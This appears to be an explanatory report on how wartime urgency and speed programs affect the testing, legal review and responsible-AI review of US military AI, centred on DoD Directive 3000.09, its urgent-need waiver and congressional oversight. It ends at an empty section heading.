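# How wartime urgency and speed programs affect the review of military AI before it is used

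## What must be checked before a military AI system is used

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes drones that follow a target without a pilot, missiles that recognise ships by their shape, and software that sorts intelligence and proposes what to strike. Armed forces have promised to check such systems before fielding them, meaning before using them in operations rather than only in tests and exercises. They test whether a system works, and their lawyers examine whether the law of war allows it. Some forces also hold it to published principles for the responsible use of AI.

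These checks take months, or years for large weapons. War and programs meant to match a rival's pace make commanders less willing to wait. The United States, Ukraine and Israel have all had to choose between checking and speed, and some have published much more than others about how they chose. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which its leaders have called the Department of War since September 2025) has set out in public directives who must do what, so its rules are the easiest place to learn what the checks involve.

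The central rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and rank possible targets and guide the weapon during its final approach. Both kinds need testing and legal review. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding.

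### Test and evaluation

Developmental testing comes first. The developer and the Pentagon office that manages the program run these tests to learn whether the design works as its engineers intended and to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. With AI, many of the faults arise from how the software and its user interact. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore lists among the things to measure emergent behavior, which nobody programmed, and calibrated trust, where operators rely on the system as much as its performance warrants. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the harder case of systems in which the operator has little or no role.

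A poor result in developmental testing goes to the official who decides whether the program moves to its next stage, but it does not stop the program by itself. For most programs, the Pentagon's research chief can only advise that official.

In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it out. Separate test organisations within the military services, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, run these trials. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), they must test a version like the one troops will receive, with trained operators. The trials must cover extreme as well ordinary conditions and the threats the system is likely to meet. A developmental test might show that a drone's camera software recognises a tank at two kilometres on a clear day, while an operational test would give the drone to an ordinary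 crew in sleet, with jamming and a plywood decoy tank nearby.

AI systems need additional checks because their models derive decision rules from examples instead of having engineers write them by hand. A model can do well on familiar examples and badly on unfamiliar ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) addresses this by dividing the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. Only the testers have the fourth, which must share no examples with the other sets and must include conditions missing from the training data. The testers also measure whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it goes wrong. After the system is fielded, testers must still be able to detect drift, a widening gap between the data the system receives and the data it was trained on.

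According to CBS News, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it was concerned that the Pentagon lacked a clear and independent view of how its weapons performed in realistic conditions. The office, which is outside the military services, approves test plans for the programs on its oversight list and reports on the results. By law, a major program may not go beyond a small initial production run until it has completed its first operational test. This is a real but limited barrier, because the program does not have to do well in the test and the director cannot veto fielding.

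The office has also shrunk. It had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The number of programs on its list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. Citing the same study, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some remaining staff now handle programs in fields where they lack expertise. Coverage is thinnest for the fastest purchases. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier", a purchasing route that bypasses some of the usual steps, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

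Directive 3000.09 requires developmental and operational testing regardless of how a system is purchased or whether the independent office oversees it. A program that drops off the office's list must therefore still be tested, but it loses the independent reviewer who would notice if the testing were inadequate.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty lasts from the weapon's study or development until its adoption. States may organise the review as they like and need not publish their findings. Ukraine is a party to the Protocol, but Israel and the United States are not.

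The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy. It began in 1974, before the Protocol existed. Lawyers in the military services conduct most of the reviews. They ask whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, whether it would cause suffering out of proportion to any military purpose, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires a legal review of the intended purchase and of any intended modification. If a weapon needs senior review, the lawyers must complete a preliminary opinion before formal development and a full one before fielding.

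A legal review can stop a weapon, because the military services may support only systems that are consistent with the law. A lawyer can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as using it only at sea. The review covers the weapon in its expected use, but the commander must still judge whether a particular strike is lawful.

When a military system uses AI, the lawyers who review it depend on the people who test it. Whether a crew can direct a self-guiding drone at soldiers and away from farmers depends on how often its software confuses the two in different light and at different ranges. A lawyer who receives thin test data can follow every step of the procedure and still reach a poorly supported opinion. Cutting trials therefore weakens the legal review, even if its procedure stays the same.

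Software that only proposes targets, for example by ranking people or buildings for attack, can influence who is killed without going through the review that a new missile would get. Lawyers disagree about when such software counts as a means or method of warfare under Article 36, and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems.

### Responsible-AI review

On 21 February 2020 the US secretary of defense adopted five principles for AI, which the directive repeats. Under "responsible", Pentagon staff must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for what the AI does. Under "equitable", the department must take deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data sources, design and documentation. A "reliable" system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and testers must examine its safety,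 security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

In June 2022 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned Pentagon offices tasks for putting these principles into practice. The tasks fall under six tenets: governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, the wider AI ecosystem, and the workforce. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees the effort, and the office's staff have built a toolkit of checklists and assessments that programs can use to check themselves against the principles.

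This review can stop very little on its own. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon’s autonomous weapon reviews*, Matthew Johnson, then acting chief of responsible AI, called Directive 3000.09 the first policy whose review process requires a program to demonstrate consistency with the principles. The toolkit for demonstrating this was voluntary, and Johnson expected its weapons version to be classified. So only the autonomous weapons that go to senior review must demonstrate this consistency to be approved. Other systems are checked against the principles mainly during operational testing, where the Department of Defense tells testers to evaluate all five.

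Auditors have found weaknesses in the rest of the oversight structure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, cites 378 reported uses of AI at the Pentagon and recommends that the chief AI officer define roles in the forum for resolving responsible-AI problems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions, GAO finds*, reported that the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. GAO also asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each. Four answered that no requirement for their project matched the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Findings from ten selected projects cannot be generalised to all 378 uses,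 but they show that a project can start with none of the principles in its requirements. A January 2026 strategy has since changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI.

### Five things that can happen to a check

When speed comes first, a check can meet one of five fates. The examples in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waived | Someone with the authority to lift a required check does so in a recorded decision. | A deputy secretary signs a memo that excuses a drone from senior review. |
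| Compressed | Reviewers do the check with less time, fewer trials or a lower standard. | Testers fly 30 trials where the plan called for 299. |
| Deferred | The force postpones the check until the system is already in use. | A brigade takes a targeting app to the front and books its operational test for next spring. |
| Exempt | The rules, as written, do not require the check for this kind of system. | An unarmed scout drone falls outside a policy on weapons. |
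| Ignored | The rules require the check, nobody does it and nobody has waived it. | A unit loads new target-recognition software overnight and never informs a lawyer. |

Only a waiver reliably leaves a record, because the requirement stands until an official with the right authority decides to waive it. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. That decision has an author and a date, even if the document is secret.

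The other outcomes are less well documented. The report on a compressed test covers the 30 flights that took place and may not mention the 269 that did not. A deferral may be recorded as a line in a schedule, but if the date passes without a test, the check has been ignored even though nobody decided to ignore it. An ignored check goes unrecorded unless an investigator looks for it.

Some exemptions from review must be documented. The directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to make programs document any finding that a weapon is of a kind that needs no senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Programs that comply leave a written record, but the requirement covers only weapons within the directive's scope. A rule can also exclude a whole technology. The manual on testing AI does not apply to generative AI, the family that includes chatbots, or to reinforcement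 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The Pentagon plans to add them when test methods mature. These systems still fall under the general rules on operational testing, but not the procedures written for AI.

A force can save months without giving up evidence by running some checks at the same time, so a short schedule does not by itself show that checks were skipped. Suppose developmental tests take three months, legal work two and operational tests four. Done one after another, they take nine months. The same work might take five if operational testers collect their own data at the developer's trials and lawyers start reading in the first week, though the lawyers cannot finish an opinion until the error rates are known. The Department of Defense encourages this kind of shared testing, which it calls integrated testing. Testers must apply set criteria before they count data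 from a shared event, and dedicated operational trials must cover whatever the shared events did not. In a separate study of weapons testing, GAO recommended testing in repeated rounds and involving testers when a program first plans its purchases.

### What fewer trials cost

Giving up evidence has a price, and for the simplest kind of test it is easy to calculate. Suppose that a drone attacks the wrong object with some unknown probability p on each flight. The chance of n flights in a row without an error is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

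p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n is more than a couple of dozen.

| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that this would allow in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

A commander who cuts the trials from 299 to 30 saves nine-tenths of the flying, but even if the drone makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is more than nine times as high. The drone may be exactly as good as before, but far less is known about it. A drone that errs on average once in 20 flights has a 21% chance of getting through 30 trials without a mistake, and about a two in ten million chance of getting through 299. A single error raises the bound and the number of flights needed. One error in 30 flights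 leaves a bound of about 15%, and a team that has seen one error needs 473 flights in all before it can claim an error rate under 1%.

These figures assume that testers start with no other knowledge. Pentagon policy favours Bayesian methods, which combine new trials with earlier test data and simulations, and can justify fewer live flights. How many fewer depends on how closely the simulation resembles the battlefield.

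The figures can also overstate a system's reliability. The formula requires independent trials, and 30 flights over the same range on the same afternoon are closer to one trial repeated than to 30 separate ones. It also assumes that the system being tested stays the same. Once engineers retrain the recognition software, the earlier flights without failures are evidence about a different version. The new version may be better on average and still fail on something the old one handled. The Pentagon's test instruction therefore calls for re-examining older data that later hardware or software changes may have affected, and Directive 3000.09 calls for retesting after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. But the directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram autonomy software rapidly, which is sensible in a war, and every rapid change makes some of the evidence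 from the last round of tests out of date.

An enemy can have the same effect without anyone touching the software. Test flights sample only the conditions that the testers arranged. If the other side starts hanging netting over its vehicles, jamming a new frequency or parking its guns beside ambulances, the drone faces conditions that the tests did not cover, and the 1% bound no longer applies to them. Opponents make such changes on purpose and look for cases in which the system fails.

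Directive 3000.09 does not specify how low the bound must be. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds. The services also have no shared standard. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) points out that each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial scenarios. These rules make it hard to prove that testing was compressed, because an outsider who learns that a system passed 30 trials cannot tell whether the original plan called for 300 or for 30.

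### The limits of the evidence

Forces seldom publish legal reviews of weapons, and test reports on the newest systems tend to be classified. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon's operational test office had removed all its public reports from its website, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had written to demand answers. A system with no public review may therefore have been reviewed in secret or not reviewed at all.

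Officials' public statements are often about the future. Under the directive, systems "will go through rigorous" verification and testing, and spokespeople also tend to use the future tense. A statement that a force will test a weapon is evidence of policy. A statement that it has tested the weapon is stronger evidence of testing, and a report that gives the number and conditions of the trials, or an account by an auditor who has read the files, is stronger still.

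Failures are also more likely to become known than successes. A strike on the wrong building leaves rubble, witnesses and sometimes an inquiry, but nobody outside the program has reason to request the file on a review that quietly stopped a bad design or on a rushed system that worked. Known cases therefore probably overstate how often a skipped check leads to harm, although some errors must be missing from the record because they pass for ordinary accidents of war, especially where the attacker controls the ground or no witness survives. Establishing cause is even harder. To prove that a waived test would have prevented a wrong strike, someone has to find the fault and show that the test would have exposed it.

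## The urgent-need waiver in US autonomous weapons policy

Directive 3000.09 has a single waiver provision, which lets the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, waive the senior review when a military need is urgent. The protection lost depends on what the review covers and which other duties remain.

### Which weapons need senior review

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress, US policy requires extra approval for autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them, contrary to a number of news reports. By default, the Department of Defense requires senior review of every autonomous weapon, including weapons that also have a semi-autonomous mode and older weapons converted to be autonomous. If a later version of an approved weapon has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets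 or expected enemy countermeasures, it must go through both stages of review again.

Paragraph 1.2.d then exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and it attacks only equipment
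- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, provided again that an operator supervises and the targets are equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

To supervise a weapon, an operator must be able to step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive's exemptions from senior review cover autonomous weapons only if they target equipment, which it calls "materiel". An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore always needs senior review.

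The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for defending crews. A gun that protects sailors is exempt only if it responds to attacks that leave people little time to react. That condition does not apply to a gun on a drone boat, even though there is no crew to protect.

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For major programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that moves a program out of early technology work. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Any operational use counts as fielding,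 so a prototype also needs this second approval before it is used in operations. A working group supports the reviewers, with members from their offices, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the test office and the Joint Staff.

| Subject | What the officials verify before formal development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. | Demonstrations have shown that the system, the training and the doctrine let them do so. |
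| Limits on an attack | The weapon will finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator. | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use take account of it. | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful. | The safety and security measures are in place, and so is a way to spot changes in surroundings, data and use. |
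| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action. | Tests assess performance in those conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them. | The use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with them. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a review. |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand. |

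Most of these standards leave room for judgment. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. A person can exercise judgment over the use of force by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without controlling it by hand. Since the directive sets no pass mark for tests, the officials also decide whether the results are good enough, given the harm that an unintended attack could do. The review mainly adds a requirement that three officials from different parts of the Pentagon agree before the weapon is in use.

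### Two invented weapons

The directive includes a flow chart of four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs this review. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon does not need the review.

A gun turret on the roof of a barracks at an overseas air base might shoot down attack drones that arrive thirty at a time, while a sergeant watches a screen and can stop the turret.

1. Do the senior officials already cover it with an earlier approval, or does it attack only what an operator selects? No. It is new, and it picks out the drones itself.
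2. Does it defend people at an installation or on a platform against very fast or massed attacks, under supervision and by firing only at equipment? Yes.

The turret is exempt, but its program must record that finding and still follow the ordinary rules on purchasing, testing and legal review. The exemption would not cover the turret if the base commander later wanted it to fire at people who climb the fence. Commanders need specific approval from the senior officials before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way the exemption does not cover.

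The second weapon is a drone that circles over a ten-kilometre stretch of road for forty minutes without radio contact and dives on any howitzer its camera recognises.

1. Does an earlier approval cover it, or does it attack only what an operator selects? No. An operator may select a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, but "any howitzer" is a general class.
2. Does it defend people against very fast or massed attacks? No, it is hunting.
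3. Does it defend an uncrewed vehicle or vessel? No.
4. Is its force non-lethal and non-kinetic? No, it carries explosives.

Senior officials must review the drone twice. If they refuse approval at either stage, the chart's final instruction is not to develop or field it.

The same aircraft could be exempt from the review if it ran different software. A drone that can attack only the three howitzers an operator has marked on a video feed is semi-autonomous and exempt. If a later update lets it choose howitzers itself, it needs review, even though it looks the same from the outside. The service that owns the drone has to notice the change and submit the drone for review. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

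### What the waiver lifts and what it leaves

The waiver, paragraph 4.2, is one sentence long. It lets the deputy secretary waive either review or both, as Breaking Defense noted in its coverage of the 2023 revision. Any of four officials may request it: the three under secretaries and the vice chairman, who between them conduct the two reviews. A general who urgently wants a weapon cannot apply to the deputy secretary under this paragraph and must first persuade one of the four. Because only one of them has to make the request, an official who favours a weapon could use the waiver to get past two colleagues who do not.

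The waiver paragraph does not define "urgent military need", set a time limit on a waiver, or require officials to review the weapon once the urgency has passed. The 2012 version used the phrase "urgent military operational need", which suggests a commander with troops in danger. Without the word "operational", the condition could more easily cover a peacetime race to match a rival, although the drafters may not have intended to change the meaning.

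A waiver can lift the approval requirement in paragraph 1.2.c and the requirements of Section 4, which include everything in the table above. The waiver does not mention Section 3, which contains the testing duties. A service with a waiver must therefore still run developmental and operational tests, retest the weapon after changes, and watch for shifts on the battlefield that call for more testing. Other paragraphs keep the AI principles in force and require the service to certify that it has trained the operators.

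The waiver removes an approval and keeps the testing requirements, but it could still let a service delay the tests until after fielding. Section 3 of the directive requires realistic tests but does not say that a service must finish them before fielding. Within the directive, that requirement comes from the fielding checklist in Section 4. Once the deputy secretary has waived the checklist, a service could send the drone to the front and schedule its operational test for the following spring, unless another rule, such as the law on major programs, required the test first.

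The waiver also removes the requirement that the three officials confirm the tests took place. The Pentagon's independent test office might still confirm this, but only if the drone is on its oversight list, which has been getting shorter.

A lawyer must still review a weapon that receives the waiver. The waiver lifts the requirement in Section 4 of the directive that legal review be completed before approval. It does not affect paragraph 2.9.c, which requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to have lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. Nor does it affect the duties in the two other Pentagon directives that the paragraph cites, on acquisition and on the law of war.

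The 2012 version allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior review but explicitly kept the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version doesn't state that exception. Its drafters probably thought paragraph 2.9.c made it unnecessary, and on a careful reading it does. But an official in a hurry now has to combine two paragraphs several pages apart to learn that the legal review is still required.

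A waiver may remove part of the legal check. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on the legality of weapons that a service submits for senior approval. If a waiver means that the service submits nothing, the general counsel is involved under the directive only when the weapon raises a "significant" legal issue. Otherwise, the only lawyers who review the weapon may be those of the service that wants it.

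### Whether anyone has used it

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Officials have since become less forthcoming. In September 2023, weeks after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on any particular weapon's review. That December, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon had still not confirmed whether any system had undergone or was undergoing review. A year later, officials remained "tight-lipped", according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States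 was developing or had already developed lethal autonomous weapons.

One explanation is that no weapon qualified for review. This fits the 2019 statement, and the Congressional Research Service still describes such weapons as not yet in widespread development. The explanation is less convincing for the years since Replicator began, but it could still hold, because a program can buy thousands of autonomous drones that are unarmed or attack only targets an operator has selected.

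Weapons with autonomous functions may also have existed but all been exempt. The exemptions cover much of what armed forces automated first, such as guns that protect ships from incoming missiles and homing munitions that an operator fires at a chosen target. For the period up to 2019, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, and the most likely account combines them. The records that programs must now keep of their exemptions could show which weapons came close to needing review, but those records are internal.

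A secret waiver is also possible, though the wording of the 2019 statement is evidence against one before that date. If no weapon had "required" a review, there was no review to waive. But if officials meant only that no weapon had been through a review, the statement would be consistent with a waiver. Their refusals to comment in later years don't show whether a waiver was granted, because officials would give the same answer whether they had approved a weapon, rejected it, waived its review or never seen it.

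Finally, a weapon that needed the review may never have reached it. If a program office wrongly classed its drone as semi-autonomous, no senior official would hear of it, and the drone would not appear in any list of approvals or waivers. The office might not know it had skipped a required review.

There is no public evidence that a deputy secretary has ever granted the waiver. The record up to 2019 makes it unlikely that one had by then, and the record since is too thin to support a conclusion.

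### What Congress must now be told

Congress has responded to the silence with provisions in three successive defense authorization acts, the annual laws that set military policy. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces all three. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act, which AGORA lists as *Congressional Notification of Changes to Department of Defense Policy*, requires the secretary of defense to brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers within 30 days of any change to the directive. The briefing must describe the change and give the reasons for it.

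Section 1066 of the act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report to the same committees. The enacted text, in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires the secretary to list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review and those not approved. Approvals and waivers must be dated. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. These lists would provide most of the information that spokespeople have declined to give. The reports must be unclassified, though they may include a classified annex, but the law does not require anyone to publish them.

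Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 added a section on these waivers, 130g, to title 10 of the US Code. AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* lists the provision as enacted, and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the code, dates the addition to 18 December 2025. The secretary must now notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or a successor to it. This duty has no end date, unlike the yearly report. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration. An official who wants a waiver therefore has to consider when it will end, which the directive itself does not require.

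Section 1061 also changed the yearly report in a way that bears on the missing exception for legal reviews. The report's list of waivers must now include any weapon that has received a waiver of "any legal review" under the directive. The deputy secretary could not grant such a waiver under the 2012 version and, on a careful reading of the 2023 version, still cannot waive the duty in paragraph 2.9.c. Lawmakers may have added the requirement because they doubted that everyone at the Pentagon would read the directive this way.

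The first yearly report should include any waiver granted before December 2025, but it covers "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so the secretary decides how far back it goes.

None of these laws gives Congress the power to stop a waiver. A notice can arrive 30 days after the deputy secretary signs, when the weapon may already have been in combat for four weeks. The duty to notify also applies only when a waiver is issued. If a new directive exempted the howitzer-hunting drone, the Pentagon could field it without a waiver and without notifying Congress. The committees would have to spot the exemption in their briefing on the revised text.

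### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose other provisions concern the wider use of AI in national security. The update has to follow a policy that calls for both eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and testing rigorously. The memorandum does not identify any of the directive's checks as unnecessary, and it does not mention the waiver. The order is therefore evidence that the White House wanted the rules changed quickly, but it does not show which rules.

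A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, objecting that 90 days might be too short to analyse how the changes could endanger US troops (Gallego, 2026). He argued that weaker safeguards raise the risk that a weapon will hit American or allied forces or civilians in a host country. The host might respond by closing its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. Enemies already look for a weapon's weak points, and the chance to split an alliance would give them another reason.

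Gallego asked six questions in the letter and requested answers by 26 June. They cover friendly fire, manipulation by adversaries, harm to civilians and whether allies have been briefed, but not how often officials have conducted or waived the senior review. The Pentagon had already been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The following week Gallego had not yet received a reply, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

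A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions, and that the department maintains this in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 text contains no such rule, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without a human in the loop. The statement may still describe how US forces were operating in 2026.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the drafters had made the directive adaptable to new technology, and that the military could be trusted to put reliability first in the weapons it fields. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that fail, since their own troops are often nearest. But this argument is weaker for urgent purchases than for ordinary ones, because a commander who is losing soldiers every day may reasonably accept a weapon of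 unknown reliability. That commander may also give less weight to the risks to civilians or to relations with an ally than three officials in Washington would.

Others have focused on the definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, and argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a larger change. It would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system, and widen the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon accordingly. Targeting software now outside the directive could then fall under it.

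A change of definition could affect far more weapons than a change to the waiver. The howitzer-hunting drone needs senior review only because "any howitzer" does not count as a specific group of targets. If a new definition allowed an operator to select "enemy artillery on this road" as a group, the drone would count as semi-autonomous without any change to its software, and it would need neither the review nor a waiver. A wider definition of a weapon would instead send more systems to the same few reviewers, which might also lead to more requests for waivers.

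The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense authorization act would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons, according to NOTUS. The testing rules would then be harder to remove, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. The draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels. The House Armed Services Committee's less detailed version instructs the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, which described the new rules' path to final passage as uncertain.

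Another Senate bill from June 2026, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, shows how lawmakers might guard against later changes in Pentagon policy. It defines the department's responsible-AI strategy as the 2022 document "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If the bill became law, later revisions to the strategy would not change the statute's meaning.

As of early December 2026, three months after the president's deadline, the latest public version of Directive 3000.09 was still the one from 2023. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the directive without announcing it. If it changed the directive, the law entitles the defense committees to a briefing within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

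On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, with powers like those of a military service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They wrote that the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 assigns the duty to submit weapons for senior review to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. A new command that bought its own autonomous weapons would still need approval for them, but the directive does not yet make it responsible for requesting that approval.

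## Urgent operational needs purchases in Iraq and Afghanistan

The waiver for autonomous weapons has no publicly known use, but US commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan often took another shortcut by filing an urgent operational need, a formal request for equipment to prevent deaths or mission failure. The Pentagon would then buy the equipment through a faster process with less testing. The Department of Defense's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (Instruction 5000.81, 2019) and the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities* now govern that process, but officials made the purchases described here under earlier versions of these rules.

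### From request to disposal

1. A commander describes a gap in equipment that threatens lives or a mission.
2. The Joint Staff validates requests from joint commands, which means confirming that the need is real and urgent. Each military service validates its own.
3. The service that has to meet the need appoints a program manager and an official who makes the later decisions. The manager compares possible solutions, including the risk to the commander if nothing arrives in time.
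4. The Pentagon finds the money, usually by taking it from other programs. If the secretary or deputy secretary determines in writing that the gap has caused combat casualties or is likely to, officials may draw up to $200 million a year on that ground from funds meant for other things. The statute sets a goal of awarding a contract within 15 days.
5. The decision official checks that the equipment can reach troops within two years, uses proven technology, needs little development and suits a fixed-price contract. The official may allow exceptions to all four conditions.
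6. Testers assess the equipment, and the decision official then approves production and fielding.
7. The program assesses the equipment again after fielding, with testers in the field if that is practical and from users' feedback if it is not.
8. Within a year of fielding, the service appoints an official to recommend discarding the equipment, keeping it for the current conflict or turning it into a permanent program. The head of the service decides within four months of the recommendation, and must renew any decision to keep it for the conflict at least every two years.

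### The testing that remains

Programs on this route generally do not need the full test plan used in ordinary programs. The first assessment must still cover performance, safety, survivability and whether troops can maintain the equipment. But the instruction does not require anyone to fix every known fault before fielding, even those that affect safety. The decision official consults the users and chooses which risks to accept, and the users adapt their tactics. For example, a truck that tips over on soft ground might be sent to the front with an order to stay on paved roads.

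The independent test office must also agree that the equipment is ready if the program is on the office's oversight list. For other programs, the service approves the test plan, and the instruction allows an operational assessment but does not clearly require one.

The statute is stricter on this point. It allows testing to be compressed or deferred, but still requires an assessment. A designated senior official may waive testing rules that would needlessly slow a purchase, but not the statute's own requirements. Those include an operational assessment under the test office's procedures and a report of any shortfall to whoever decides on deployment. The Pentagon's procedures may not require a shortfall to determine the decision, so the equipment can still be fielded despite one. If it is deployed before operational testing is complete, the test director is entitled to records from the field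 to finish the testing.

Neither text contains a step for the legal review of weapons, so an official who follows only the urgent-purchase rules could miss it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

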